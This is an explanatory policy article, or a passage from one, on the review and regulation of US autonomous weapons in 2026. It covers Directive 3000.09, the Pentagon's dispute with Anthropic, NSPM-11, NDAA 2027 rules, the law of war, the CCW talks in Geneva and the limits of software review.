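A loitering weapon that targets radars is not exempt, because it attacks instead of defending. Even a link that let an operator watch and abort the attack would not make it exempt. If the army later wanted to use the weapon against supply trucks, the weapon would have to go through both reviews again. Adding one more model of air defence radar might not require new reviews, since someone could argue that the change isn't substantial. A drone that found the same radars but only jammed them would be exempt under the fourth rule. That seems right, because jamming the wrong radar usually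 does less harm than blowing it up, although jamming an airport's radar could still endanger aircraft.

Software that assigns targets is the hardest of the three to classify. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that suggests targets to an officer falls outside it. If the program sends orders straight to a hundred drones, the program and drones together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. But an army may buy the program from one company and the drones from another, and each purchase could look exempt on its own. The officer's approval may also be a formality, as it would be for an officer approving 240 targets an hour. The software could then be choosing the targets in practice without having gone through senior review.

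To close this gap, reviewers would have to examine the whole chain from sensor to warhead whenever someone connects new parts. That would be slow for a force that connects new parts every month, but reviewers who examine each part alone can miss the most dangerous combination.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon moved to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including Hegseth's order to label the company a supply chain risk.

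The dispute was about who may rule out a particular use, as Anthropic had not refused to take part in war. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, not its contractors, should decide which uses to rule out. But a supplier who thinks its model is unfit for a weapon may be right, and reviewers need to hear such warnings. If a company can lose its government business by refusing a use, other suppliers have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

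"Any lawful use" also restrains the Pentagon less than it may seem to, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite.

### NSPM-11 and the rewrite

President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June 2026 in NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department is then to review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

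NSPM-11 also turned the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into a general rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it calls for the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal describes the condition for termination as a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy, with waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable, but in that summary the duty concerns censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not attacks on the wrong target.

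On 12 June, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. He asked about friendly fire involving both weapons and software that recommends targets. He also asked whether enemies might cause accidents on purpose. If an American drone killed civilians in a country that hosts American bases, that country might close them, so an enemy could gain more from tricking the drone than from shooting it down. Other questions were whether allies know which autonomous weapons are on or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff to study civilian harm.

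The letter set a deadline of 26 June. It objected in particular to combining a 90-day rewrite with the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust has some basis, since troops are often the first victims of an unreliable weapon, but the Patriot crews of 2003 also wanted reliable weapons and still shot down friendly aircraft.

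By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new directive. There was no reliable report that it had issued one, though it may have done so without releasing the text. The 2023 version remains the latest available to the public.

In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 31 December as the date for discussing the new command's powers with Congress and 7 January for nominating its commander. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

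### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could write limits into law, and the Pentagon could not then change them alone. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted the inclusion of a set of rules that came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

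The Senate committee's rules would turn the directive's reviews into law. They would also require weapons to:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control
- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because they are much more common than disasters. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

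Read strictly, the rules on supervision and intervention would be a major change. A Harpy-like weapon would break them because it has no link back to its crew and so can't be supervised. A looser reading would require only that the weapon can accept a stop command when the link works, so a drone could keep attacking after an enemy jammed its link. This difference matters more than anything else in the text, and clarifying it now would be much easier than settling a dispute later.

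The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposes a robotics command. It relies on the testing office to confirm that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut in that office's budget the same year.

Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December and that differences remained. The House text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and the availability of the testing office's annual reports. It remained unclear whether the Senate committee's rules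 on supervision and records would become law.

### What the law of war demands

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever Congress decides. The rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

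Autonomous weapons can sometimes satisfy the rule of distinction, at least against targets such as warships, which few civilian objects resemble. Proportionality is harder because it also depends on what surrounds the target. A radar on a bare hill and the same radar on the roof of an apartment block send out identical signals, but an attack on the second could kill dozens of families. Software that only recognises radars can't distinguish these cases, so the commander has to make that judgment before launch.

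The duty to call off an attack is also hard to meet with a weapon that has no communications link. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a loitering weapon may strike hours after the last human decision.

Governments have a fourth duty. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified that treaty but has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

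The legal review of an ordinary weapon can be fairly general. A rifle passes because soldiers can use it lawfully, and each soldier is responsible for not shooting civilians. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of the soldier's decision, and its error rate may be acceptable at sea but far too high in a town. A useful review therefore has to approve the weapon for particular targets and places, and it needs test results from those places, which lawyers can't produce themselves.

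### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

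The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. This argument is convincing when the commander has done something wrong. A commander who sends a truck-hunting drone into a town full of trucks has made a reckless choice, whatever target the drone then selects.

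The reply is weaker as a description of criminal law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so its commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to treat the drone as a weapon and charge the person who launched it. War crimes usually require intent, or at least recklessness, and a commander who used an approved weapon within its approved limits would probably have neither.

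But that is also true of many human mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. No one faced a court-martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. Compensation doesn't require anyone to prove criminal intent, so a state can pay for its drones' mistakes in the same way.

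Autonomy could widen the existing responsibility gap. The more decisions software takes over, the more wrong attacks will result from a combination of small failures, such as an engineer's assumption, a missed test and a hurried approval. None of these is bad enough to punish, and each person involved can truthfully blame the others.

The best remedy is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. An American military safety standard, which the directive applies to autonomous weapons, already requires an official to accept the risk that remains after engineers have done what they can, with more senior officials accepting greater risks. Reviewers could extend this to operating limits, so that one person signs for the permitted targets, another for the software version and the commander for the place and time. Records like those described in the Senate bill would then let investigators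 work out whose decision had failed. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that every wrongful death must have a culprit, but the law on crewed weapons doesn't meet that standard either.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

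*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text shrank over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the text in brackets to mark them as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

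A group of experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. China has taken a position in between. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways people don't expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, so a ban limited to such weapons would prohibit very little.

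Russia is right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. But those rules don't set a maximum search time or number of attacks, or require a link to an operator. Each state can decide for itself that a six-hour search is lawful, and other states have no agreed standard by which to object.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because the experts have already spent years on a draft and either Russia or the United States can still block a binding result in 2028.

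Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 landmine treaty. They would get stronger rules sooner, but without the countries that are building the largest autonomous forces. Such a treaty might still influence what arms companies sell and what allies allow on their territory. Members might also leave it in a crisis, as five states that border Russia recently left the landmine treaty for fear of invasion.

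### What review can and can't do

Review works best against known hazards. A reviewer with a good list can ask whether the drone stops at its boundary, what it does when it loses contact and whether it has encountered decoys, and can refuse approval until someone has tested the answers. These questions are especially useful before development, because adding a separate stop switch to a drawing costs far less than adding one to 10,000 finished drones. But no reviewer would have asked about the International Date Line before the F-22s crossed it unless someone had already seen that kind of failure.

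A more basic problem is that software can change faster than it can be reviewed. The Pentagon introduced procedures for AI-assisted software development in September 2026 (Harper, 2026), and faster development usually means more frequent updates. If a review takes two months and a new version comes out every week, the approved version is eight or nine versions old by the time the review ends.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose each weekly update changes the software's decision in a random 1 percent of cases. No single update looks large enough to require a new review, but after a year the drones could decide about 40 percent of cases differently from the version the officials approved.

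A sensible fix is to compare each update with the last approved version rather than last week's. Testers could keep a fixed set of several thousand images and require a new review once the two versions give different answers on more than 2 percent of them. In the example, the third update would trigger a review. Reviewers could also approve some kinds of change in advance, as American regulators do for medical software that uses AI, so that a corrected map wouldn't have to wait for three senior officials. A fixed set of images can't cover every situation, and developers might tune their software to it, so testers would need to replace some of the images regularly.

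Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. That is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against review, because a requirement that someone other than the developer test each major change won't go out of date when the software improves.

Review is also unreliable when the reviewer wants the product to succeed. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing employees. An early safety analysis assumed the software could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the regulator never fully assessed the change.

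The Pentagon's recent rules for weapons that shoot down drones create a similar pressure. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September memo requires officials who approve such weapons to treat delay as an operational risk. Under a later version, officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which is responsible for fielding these weapons quickly. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews go to the department's chief lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The task force also keeps the shared assessments of the weapons' hazards.

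Delay can be dangerous when unknown drones are flying over military bases, and a single store of hazard data spares each service from repeating the same work. The chief lawyers also still receive the reviews. But the record includes every request an official turns down and omits approvals of unsafe weapons until something goes wrong. The Pentagon could correct this by also logging the risk of each approval and sending both lists to an office with no stake in the decision.
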